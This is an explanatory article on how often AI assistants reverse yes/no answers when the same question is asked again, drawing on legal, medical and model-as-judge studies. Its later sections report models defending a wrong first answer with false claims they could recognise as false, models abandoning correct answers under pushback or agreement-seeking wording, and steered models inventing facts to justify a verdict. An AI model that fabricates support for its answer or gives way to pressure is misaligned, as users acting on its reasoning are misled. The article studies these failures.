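# Should an assistant give a yes/no answer it would reverse if asked again?

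## What does it mean for an assistant to reverse its answer on resampling?

A chat assistant built on a large language model draws each answer at random from a range of possible answers, so the same yes/no question can get a yes the first time and a no the second. This hardly matters for a pub-quiz question, but people also ask assistants about law, medicine and money. When somebody will act on the answer, the assistant's designers have to decide whether it should give the answer anyway, give it with a warning, or withhold it.

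Resampling means giving the same model the same input again to get a fresh answer. For example, a tenant who has moved out wants the deposit back. The lease lets the landlord keep the deposit if the tenant leaves without written notice, and this tenant gave notice by text message. The tenant pastes the clause into an assistant, describes the text message, and asks whether the clause lets the landlord keep the money. The assistant says yes and gives two paragraphs of reasons. If someone put the identical input to the same model 19 more times, each time in a new conversation with no trace of the earlier ones, the answer might be yes in 14 of the 20 runs and no in the other 6. The tenant, who asked only once, saw nothing to suggest that the model would sometimes answer no.

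### One draw from many possible answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

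A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If yᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" at 70% and "no" at 30% when the temperature, T, is 1. Halving T squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, which raises "yes" to 84%. Doubling T from 1 takes the square root of the odds, which lowers "yes" to 60%. As T approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 100%. By convention, software set to a temperature of zero always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

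The tenant's answer runs to hundreds of tokens, though, and its verdict may be determined well before the word "yes" or "no". One sample might begin with the purpose of the notice requirement (the landlord knew the tenant was leaving) and another with what "written" ordinarily means in a lease. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference in emphasis can lead to the opposite verdict. Whether models reach the verdict through their reasoning or settle on it first is a separate question, but contradictory answers can each look respectable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model had decided the same dispute both ways. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to competing arguments. A tenant who reads one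 such answer closely will therefore not learn from it that the model would reverse its verdict on another sample.

### Yes-share, stability and flip rate

The yes-share, p, is the long-run fraction of fresh samples that answer yes to the tenant's question. It can't be observed directly, only estimated. Fourteen yeses in twenty samples give an estimate of 70%, but with so few samples, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to about 85%, so yes may not even be the majority answer. The arithmetic assumes that p is 70%.

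Stability is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define it this way and give the example of 14 matching answers out of 20, a stability of 70%. On a yes/no question, stability lies between 50% and 100%. It doesn't depend on which answer is more common, so it is 70% whether 70% or 30% of the answers are yes.

The flip rate is the chance that two fresh samples contradict each other. The samples can come out yes then no, or no then yes, and each order has probability p(1-p), so the flip rate is 2p(1-p). For the tenant, this is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Two tenants with the same lease and the same facts who typed the same words would have a 42% chance of getting opposite answers.

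| Stability | Chance that one user gets the less common answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

At a stability of 70%, the flip rate is not far below that of a coin toss. Even at 90%, nearly one in five pairs of users would get contradictory answers. How often real assistants fall in the upper rows varies widely with the model and the subject.

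These numbers describe the model's output, not whether the output is correct. A yes-share of 70% does not mean a 70% chance that the landlord may keep the deposit, and a model can give a wrong answer on every one of twenty samples.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

With several leading models, developers can no longer use the obvious remedy for reversals, which is to set the temperature to zero and get the same answer every time. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting.

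Even where the setting exists, greedy decoding would only hide the split from the tenant. They would hear the same verdict every time, but the model's samples would still divide 14 to 6 at the normal setting. That verdict could also be the minority one, because picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always lead to the verdict that most samples reach.

In practice, temperature zero does not guarantee repetition either. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The wording varied much more than the answers. On a two-option task about whether a set of directions leads back to the start, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions,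 but word-for-word identical text on only 46%. On four-option college mathematics questions, it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of them.

The cause begins with rounding, since computers store these numbers with limited precision and the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the logits.

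The order of the additions can change even when the input does not, and Thinking Machines Lab traces this to batching. To save money, a provider processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The tenant's answer can thus depend on how busy the service is at that moment, although the other requests affect only the rounding and none of their content leaks. Many engineers blamed parallel hardware, on which separate calculations finish in an unpredictable sequence. The lab rejects this as the main explanation because the operations a model normally uses give identical results when they run on identical data.

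The lab tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The 80 texts should not be read as 80 opinions, since "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true. For a yes/no question, such a difference matters only if it changes the answer.

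Hardware is another source of variation. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under greedy decoding on twelve set-ups that differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. For one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups when the arithmetic used a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit arithmetic the spread disappeared. In one pair of runs that diverged, the most probable next word was "know" in the first run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in the second (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, however small its lead, and everything after that word can then differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*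 (2026) notes that routines unaffected by batch size still give results that depend on the processor's design, and proposes arithmetic that matches to the last bit across designs.

Most users sample at a temperature above zero, where rounding can change an answer by shifting the token probabilities. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts by repeating identical prompts 50 times. Most probabilities barely moved. The noise was appreciable for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 and 1. This follows from the softmax formula. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits shifts the probability p of either one in proportion to p(1-p), which is 0.21 at 70% and only 0.01 at 99%. This is half the flip rate formula, applied to a single token. Rounding noise therefore has most effect when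 either token already had a substantial chance of being sampled, and for an answer like the tenant's, ordinary sampling randomness probably contributes more to reversals than rounding does.

### Rewording and pushback

People also complain that an assistant "changed its answer" when the input was different. The tenant might rephrase the question as "The landlord can keep it, right?" Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested such rewordings of yes/no questions in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. Many models became more likely to answer yes when the wording invited agreement. They were especially inconsistent when the rewording used an antonym. If "May the landlord keep the deposit?" becomes "Must the landlord return it?", a consistent model should switch from yes to no. A model that answered yes to both questions on every sample would contradict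 itself, even though its flip rate on resampling would be zero for each.

The tenant might also argue back. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. Seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. The paper also calls this a flip rate, but it measures how often a model gives up a correct answer after seeing a bad argument, so it isn't comparable to the tenant's 42%. Changing an answer after pushback is not always a fault. If the tenant adds that the lease elsewhere counts electronic messages as writing, the model should reconsider.

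An older experiment helps separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told Gemini 1.5 Flash "You are wrong" on mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell from 41.0% to a low of 29.1%. When they repeated the question without comment, accuracy moved by only 0.2% to 2.8%. This suggests that the pressure caused the steep fall, but it is weak evidence that individual answers held steady, since total accuracy can stay level while answers flip in both directions.

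Resampling repeats the question in the same words, and nobody has objected to the first answer, so a reversal cannot be a response to anything the user did.

### Confidence, silence and stakes

The tenant can't judge how far to trust the yes from stability alone. Calibration is how closely stated or measured confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. When a well-calibrated model attaches 70% confidence to its verdicts, about 70% of them are right. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out the errors.

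An assistant that can identify some of its doubtful answers can abstain, which means declining to give a verdict. It may still explain the clause or list what the answer depends on. Coverage is the share of questions on which it gives a verdict. If it abstains on 20 questions out of 100, its coverage is 80%.

Abstaining has drawbacks, so it makes most sense when the question is high-stakes, meaning that the user will act on the verdict and a wrong one would be harmful or hard to undo. The topic alone does not determine the stakes. A law student who asks about the same clause for a seminar loses little from a wrong answer, but the tenant may drop the claim and lose the deposit after a mistaken yes, or spend money on a losing case after a mistaken no.

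## How often do assistants reverse yes/no answers on legal, medical and scientific questions?

In published tests, leading commercial models reversed their answers to anywhere from none to about half of the questions. The highest rates come from 2024 models and from disputes on which judges had disagreed. Rates tend to be lower for newer models and textbook-style questions, but there are exceptions. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 gave mixed advice about a medical emergency.

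### Disputes that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose hard cases, using 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which a three-judge panel had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They told it to make the two arguments equally strong and give no hint of who had won. They then asked three other models which party should prevail, 20 times per question, at temperature zero.

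Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 53 of the 500 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%). The researchers also put 50 of the questions to o1, whose temperature OpenAI fixes at 1.0, and it contradicted itself at least once on 14 (28%, plus or minus 12 percentage points). So o1 was probably more consistent than GPT-4o, despite its higher temperature.

Each of the three main models gave mixed answers to a mostly different set of questions. If their instability had been independent, all three would have given mixed answers to about 11 or 12 of the same questions by chance. They did so on 24, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Some questions are evidently harder for every model, but most of the instability was particular to one. A developer therefore can't assume that two models will be unstable on the same questions.

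One of the 24 depended on a free-speech rule that a restriction on commercial activity must go no further than the state's interest requires. The models' rulings differed on whether the restriction met this standard, and they upheld it only when they found that it did. This fits the legal expert's judgment that the opposing analyses were both sound. The word "written" in the tenant's clause is similarly open to interpretation.

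Models can also contradict one another without any of them reversing. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better deal was available and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Resampling GPT-5 on those questions would have shown no reversals, but a client who switched to Claude would usually have received the opposite advice.

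National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports 1,000 runs per legal task on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings meant to maximise consistency. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on bar-exam-style multiple-choice questions. On tasks that applied legal principles to new facts, consistency ranged from 17% to 61% depending on the model, and from 62% to 92% when the tasks were shorter and had fewer parts.

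Those last figures overstate how often the verdict changed, because an answer counted as consistent only if both its reasoning and its outcome matched. Two answers that both said the tenant could recover the deposit, but for different reasons, would have counted as inconsistent. Still, the difference between the exam questions and the analysis tasks is large, and a lease dispute is much more like the analysis tasks.

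### What an ordinary word covers

Some American judges have begun to ask chatbots what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, did so in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, and again in a criminal case over the phrase "physically restrained". He reasoned that models can show how people ordinarily use words because they train on so much everyday writing.

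*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance scenarios. In a typical scenario, the model had to decide whether a satnav that was in the car during an accident counts as a car "accessory". The researchers worded each question in nine ways, including as "yes or no", as "no or yes", with a negation, as a statement to agree or disagree with, and as a choice between options A and B. Slight changes of format could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' judgments correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 American English speakers who had judged the same scenarios.

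The researchers measured the probability that the model's first token would be a yes or a no, without resampling answers. For a model that answers in one word at a temperature of 1, that probability is in effect the share of yes answers, so a single run is enough to find it. This doesn't work for an assistant that writes two paragraphs about the lease before answering. Sensitivity to wording isn't a substitute for the flip rate either. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) separates stability under rewording from stability under repetition in models that grade other models' work, and finds that a model can gain one while losing the other.

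### True or false: 719 research hypotheses

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They gave ChatGPT the identical prompt ten times for each hypothesis, first with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and again with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

Their 72.9% figure for 2025 is the share of hypotheses that GPT-5 mini judged correctly all ten times, not its consistency rate. The model was also consistent on the 13.9% that it judged incorrectly all ten times. It therefore gave identical answers on 86.8% of the hypotheses and reversed itself at least once on about 13%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives identical answers on 80.2% and reversals on about 20%.

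Even the lower rate may make the model look more reliable than it is. When the published study had failed to support a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini judged it correctly only 16.4% of the time, because it tended to call nearly everything true. A model that favours one answer so strongly will seldom reverse, whatever it is asked.

### Medical facts and triage

The medical study closest to a plain yes/no test is *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It tested the models on 240 true/false questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, drawn from a training textbook. Each model answered the questions in five rounds, three days apart, with the temperature at zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its answer at least once on 34 questions (14.2%), while ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast each did so on between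 11 and 16 (5% to 7%).

Advice on whether to see a doctor varied more. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 real patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Each model assessed each description ten times at a temperature of 1.0, choosing between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care. GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 5 cases, the newer o4-mini-high on 20, and GPT-4.5 on none. There was no clear trend over time.

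Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. Every model identified one of them in every run. GPT-5 identified the other in eight runs out of ten without its reasoning mode and in seven out of ten with it, the same 70% stability as in the tenant's example. In the remaining runs it advised something less urgent, which could be fatal.

In this test, the GPT-5 models were less consistent with reasoning on. Kopka and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and equals 1 for perfect agreement. With reasoning on, kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2, from 0.89 to 0.69 for GPT-5.1, and from 0.68 to 0.65 for GPT-5. In the legal test, however, the reasoning model o1 was more consistent than GPT-4o. These mixed results don't show that more reasoning generally leads to fewer reversals.

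Small open models, which hospitals and companies can run on their own machines, reverse their answers much more often. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times and called the model consistent if at least nine answers matched. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MedQA (1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam) and MMLU-Redux (general knowledge).

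On MedQA, the small model Llama 3 8B was consistent on 72% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, 39% at 0.7 and 25% at 1.0. MedLlama3, a model of similar size with extra training on medical data, stayed between 88% and 96%. On MMLU-Redux, models roughly six to ten times larger than Llama 3 8B were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions, depending on the model and temperature. These larger models were not tested on MedQA.

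### Models that judge other models

A lot of data on repeated questions comes from language models used as judges. Developers often have one model read two answers written by other models and pick the better one. Reversals are easy to count because each verdict is short and developers need thousands of them.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. The figure reached 56% on one reasoning task, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan calls this minority share a flip rate, but the chance that two runs disagree is higher. On a yes/no question with a minority share of 13.6%, it is 23.5%.

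Some of this inconsistency came from the order of the two answers, which changed at random between runs. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever answer came first, so a change in order could reverse its verdict even without sampling noise.

The average is also misleading because instability varied so much between tasks. The median minority share was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the tasks produced no dissent. Most of the instability came from coding, writing and reasoning tasks. It depended far more on the task category than on the judge, whereas in the split-court test most of it was specific to the model. The difference may be partly because both judges came from OpenAI.

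*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that changed verdicts were similarly concentrated in certain items, at temperature zero with ten repeats. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one standard set of comparisons. On two such sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. On the items where Gemini ever changed its verdict, it did so about 40% of the time.

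Jev, a different kind of model from an assistant, gives a probability with each choice, so a researcher can see how close each decision was. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test in which Jev decided five times whether answers met the criteria of a grading scheme. On a set of chemistry answers, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of the items, and in every such case its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. An assistant's average reversal rate is therefore a poor guide to any one question, because most questions may carry almost no risk of a reversal while a few carry close to an even chance of one.

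### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these percentages up and conclude that, say, ChatGPT is safer on thalassemia than on appeals. The number of repeats alone rules this out. If p is the yes-share, the chance that n samples include both a yes and a no is

1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

and it rises quickly with n.

| Stability | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
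| 70% | 42% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

A question that gets the same answer on 95% of runs would usually count as consistent in a five-round test like Zhong and colleagues', but would usually count as unstable in a 20-run test like Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's. With 1,000 runs, even a question that gets the same answer 99.9% of the time would more likely than not produce a contradiction.

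The split-court test also counted a question as unstable whether one answer in 20 differed from the rest or the answers divided evenly. A second try would therefore reverse fewer than 10.6% of Claude 3.5's answers, even though 10.6% of its questions were unstable. If all 53 of those questions had split 19 to 1, two users asking the same randomly chosen question would have received opposite answers about 1% of the time. If all had split 10 to 10, it would have been about 5%. The same bounds for Gemini 1.5 are roughly 5% and 25%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions just short of full stability, and Claude 3.5 did not, so the models probably differ less in how often they reverse an answer than in how many unstable questions they have.

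The other definitions affect the measured reversal rates in different ways. Pinhanez and colleagues still count answers as consistent when one in ten differs. The triage study's count of mixed cases includes only switches between right and wrong answers, so a model could alternate between two wrong urgency levels without being counted. Tests with three or five options allow disagreements that a yes/no question does not.

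The choice of questions may matter most. Competent judges had disagreed on every split-court case, and the summaries were deliberately written to balance the arguments. The thalassemia questions were about facts stated in a textbook. Yagubyan's judges compared pairs of answers chosen for being close in quality. None of these sets resembles the mix of questions people ask an assistant, so none of the rates can be used as the overall chance of a reversal.

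Several of these tests set the temperature to zero, while chat apps usually default to a higher setting. When Yagubyan reran the comparisons at zero, the average minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The legal rates at temperature zero may well be lower than those users of the same models would have seen in practice.

### Models released in 2026

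Most of the models above date from 2024 or 2025. There is less evidence on 2026 models, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested some on contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. They gave each model a whole contract and a statement about it, such as that copying confidential information is allowed. The model had to label the statement as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. Each model received the same request 12 times for each of 30 judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on all 30, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 24.

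The sample of 30 judgments is small, so Gemini's zero reversals are compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 10%, and Terra's 6 with a rate of roughly 8% to 39%. The researchers also varied the request by showing the model other statements about the same contract or asking for several answers at once. Across 12 such requests, Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on only 23 of the 30 judgments. These irrelevant changes led it to reverse more answers than repeating the same request did.

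GPT-6 Astra was tested only in an earlier round, in which each judgment was requested in four formats, three times per format. It gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 of the 30 judgments, so its answers to identical requests agreed on at least those 28.

For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues submitted 150 patients' questions about breathing problems twice each through the ordinary web interfaces in July 2026. Physicians checked the paired answers for differences that could change what a patient does, such as how soon they seek care. They found such differences in 6% of the pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15% for Grok 4.1. The two rounds were several days apart, so the companies may have changed something in between, and the researchers do not attribute the differences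 to sampling alone.

OpenAI's Luna was one of the less consistent new models in two unrelated tests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports how often models gave the same answer when asked identically worded moral questions days or weeks apart: 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku and 85.6% for Luna at a temperature of 1. Because the questions were yes/no, the remainder estimates how often a model reversed its answer, about 14% for Luna. In a spot check described in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Luna graded 82 items twice and gave the same grade both times on 71 (86.6%).

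The related model GPT-5.6 Sol did better as a judge, changing none of its 96 repeated decisions in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), compared with two changes for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.4. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, covers a broader range of developers and reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. Each model's rate is an average across plain repetition and two small changes to the prompt, which were adding a random string to the instructions and swapping the order of opposing arguments. The researchers also chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure.

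No published results show how often the strongest models of December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4) repeat their answers to yes/no questions. Older results trend towards fewer reversals, but the trend is too uneven to assume that untested models no longer have the problem.

The contract test is the closest in subject to the tenant's question, and it would suggest that most new models give a fairly steady answer. But its questions are mostly about what a contract says. The tenant already knows what the lease says and needs to know whether a text message counts as written notice, which is more like the questions on which the appeals courts disagreed.

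## Does the assistant settle on yes or no before it has reasoned?

An assistant sometimes settles on yes or no before it has reasoned, depending mostly on whether it writes its answer or its reasoning first and on how hard the question is. If its reply opens with "Yes", with no reasoning before it, the assistant has already settled, because any reasoning that follows comes too late to inform that answer. If it reasons first, it often leans towards its eventual answer from the start on easy questions, but tends to form its answer during the reasoning on hard ones. Settling on an answer before writing the reasoning meant to support it is called early commitment. It limits what the tenant can learn from the assistant's two paragraphs of reasons, and what a developer can learn from asking the question again.

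### When the verdict comes first

Suppose the tenant's assistant writes "Yes" before anything else. The model produced that word in a single step, and every later token depends on it. Training has made the model good at continuing text coherently, and the coherent way to continue "Yes" is to argue for yes. If the model had happened to sample "No" instead, it would have argued for no in the same way.

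Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT available at the time. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that they expected to be too hard to answer in one step. The first set asked whether a number was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another.

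GPT-4's first token was yes or no in 95.67% of its replies, and ChatGPT's in 98.40%. GPT-4 was wrong on 83.4% of the questions and ChatGPT on 60.1%, and they backed up their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, which multiply to 9,685. Yet when Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims separately in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. They use the term "snowballing" for when a model commits to a mistake and then makes further mistakes to stay consistent with it, including ones it can recognise as false.

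The error rates are a poor measure of GPT-4's general accuracy, because the right answer was yes for every prime and no for every senator and flight question. A model with a habit of answering the other way would have scored close to zero. The recognition test is more informative, because it suggests that a false statement in the tenant's two paragraphs need not come from a gap in what the model knows about leases. The model may have made it up to support the "Yes" it had already written.

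Sampling more randomly barely changed GPT-4's error rate, which was 83.4% at temperature zero and 81.7% at 0.9. On most questions, then, the wrong first word likely had most of the probability.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering, and it cut GPT-4's error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Both models now got every senator question right. Reasoning gives the model many steps instead of one, and each step can use the results of earlier steps. Snowballing still occurred, but it now began with an early mistake in the reasoning instead of an early yes or no. In about 95% of the few answers that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a false claim that it rejected when asked separately.

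These experiments are dated, since leading assistants have reasoned before answering for some time. Users often can't see this reasoning, so the tenant can't tell whether a reply that opens with "Yes" followed pages of reasoning or none.

### One word can redirect the reasoning

When a model reasons first, its verdict no longer depends on the draw of the first word, but it can still depend on the draw of a single token in the reasoning. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5. They had the model write one complete answer. At each token in that answer, they tried every likely alternative (up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%) and let the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. This gave them the spread of final answers the model might still reach from every point in the text. A forking token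 is one where a different draw would have changed that spread sharply.

One of their questions required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first few dozen tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model sampled "Mia" as the first word of a name, completed it as Mia Sara (an actress born on June 19 of another year), and almost all the uncertainty disappeared. The model's measured confidence would have been about 40% at the first token of this answer and about 100% at the last.

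Some forks looked trivial. In an arithmetic problem, the likely total depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

The researchers examined 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers on a letter puzzle, in 43% on a general knowledge test, and in about 30% on each of two mathematics sets and a set of questions that required several facts. They found none on the only yes/no task, which was to work out whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. That result is weak evidence about the tenant's question, because the coin task is very simple and in most answers without an abrupt change the model had been confident of one outcome throughout. A lease clause with two reasonable readings is more likely to leave the outcome open until the model writes something that favours one reading.

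### Measuring when yes pulls ahead of no

Bigelow and colleagues' method is expensive, at about a million tokens for each answer they analysed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, a different team from the one that studied snowballing, use a cheaper measure designed for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each token of the reasoning, they compute how probable it is that the model would continue at once with a yes verdict, and how probable that it would continue with a no verdict. The measure, written δ, is the log-odds of yes against no:

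δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The two verdicts are equally likely when δ is zero, and yes is more likely when δ is positive. The share of the probability on yes is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)), so a δ of 0.85 corresponds to a 70:30 split in favour of yes.

Zhang and colleagues then define the commitment time as the first token at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 (a share of about 88%) and after which it never falls behind. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the point where a reader could first see the verdict.

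The experiment tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simple arithmetic, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several short lines and put its verdict on the last one. Across four versions of the task, the average lead was between 17 and 31 tokens, in answers of about 37 to 54 tokens. In a stricter repeat with tidier output formats, the lead shrank to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. A lead of three or four tokens may be little more than the words that introduce the verdict. The lead was positive in every version, which is a more stable finding than its size, and the size should not be used to predict the lead in a reply about a lease.

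The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. On one version, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model got ten questions wrong, and it had committed early to the wrong answer on eight of them.

Commitment in this sense can also be identified only in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that counted the model as committed once one answer was well ahead and had led for three tokens in a row. On the odd-or-even questions, the leading answer was the final one only about 52% of the time, no better than a coin toss. On the comparison questions, it was the final one 95% of the time. How well a strong early lead predicts the final answer therefore depends on the kind of question.

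Another difference is that this measure gives the verdict the model would write if it had to answer immediately, whereas Bigelow and colleagues estimated the verdict it would reach if it carried on reasoning. A model can be very likely to say yes if stopped halfway through and still have a fair chance of finishing with no.

### Reading and changing the answer in advance

A third way to look for early commitment is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from these numbers.

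Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict how five small models would answer four kinds of two-option question. They used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They scored each probe by AUROC, here the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will answer yes above one it will answer no. Every model's probe reached at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour. Scores ran from 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a statement about sport was plausible, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

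Deduction was also where reasoning helped most. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, one of the larger models, from 65.4% to 89.6%. On the social questions, where the answer was easiest to predict, reasoning changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the signal that predicts the answer helps produce it. They used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. The pattern was the difference between the average activations before a yes and before a no. Steering often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. Some models then made up facts to support the new answer. One, steered towards calling a sentence plausible, stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

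However, the steering continued through the final answer, so part of its effect may have come from changing the yes or no directly. None of the five models was specially trained to reason. On the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, the probe had some success but steering had little.

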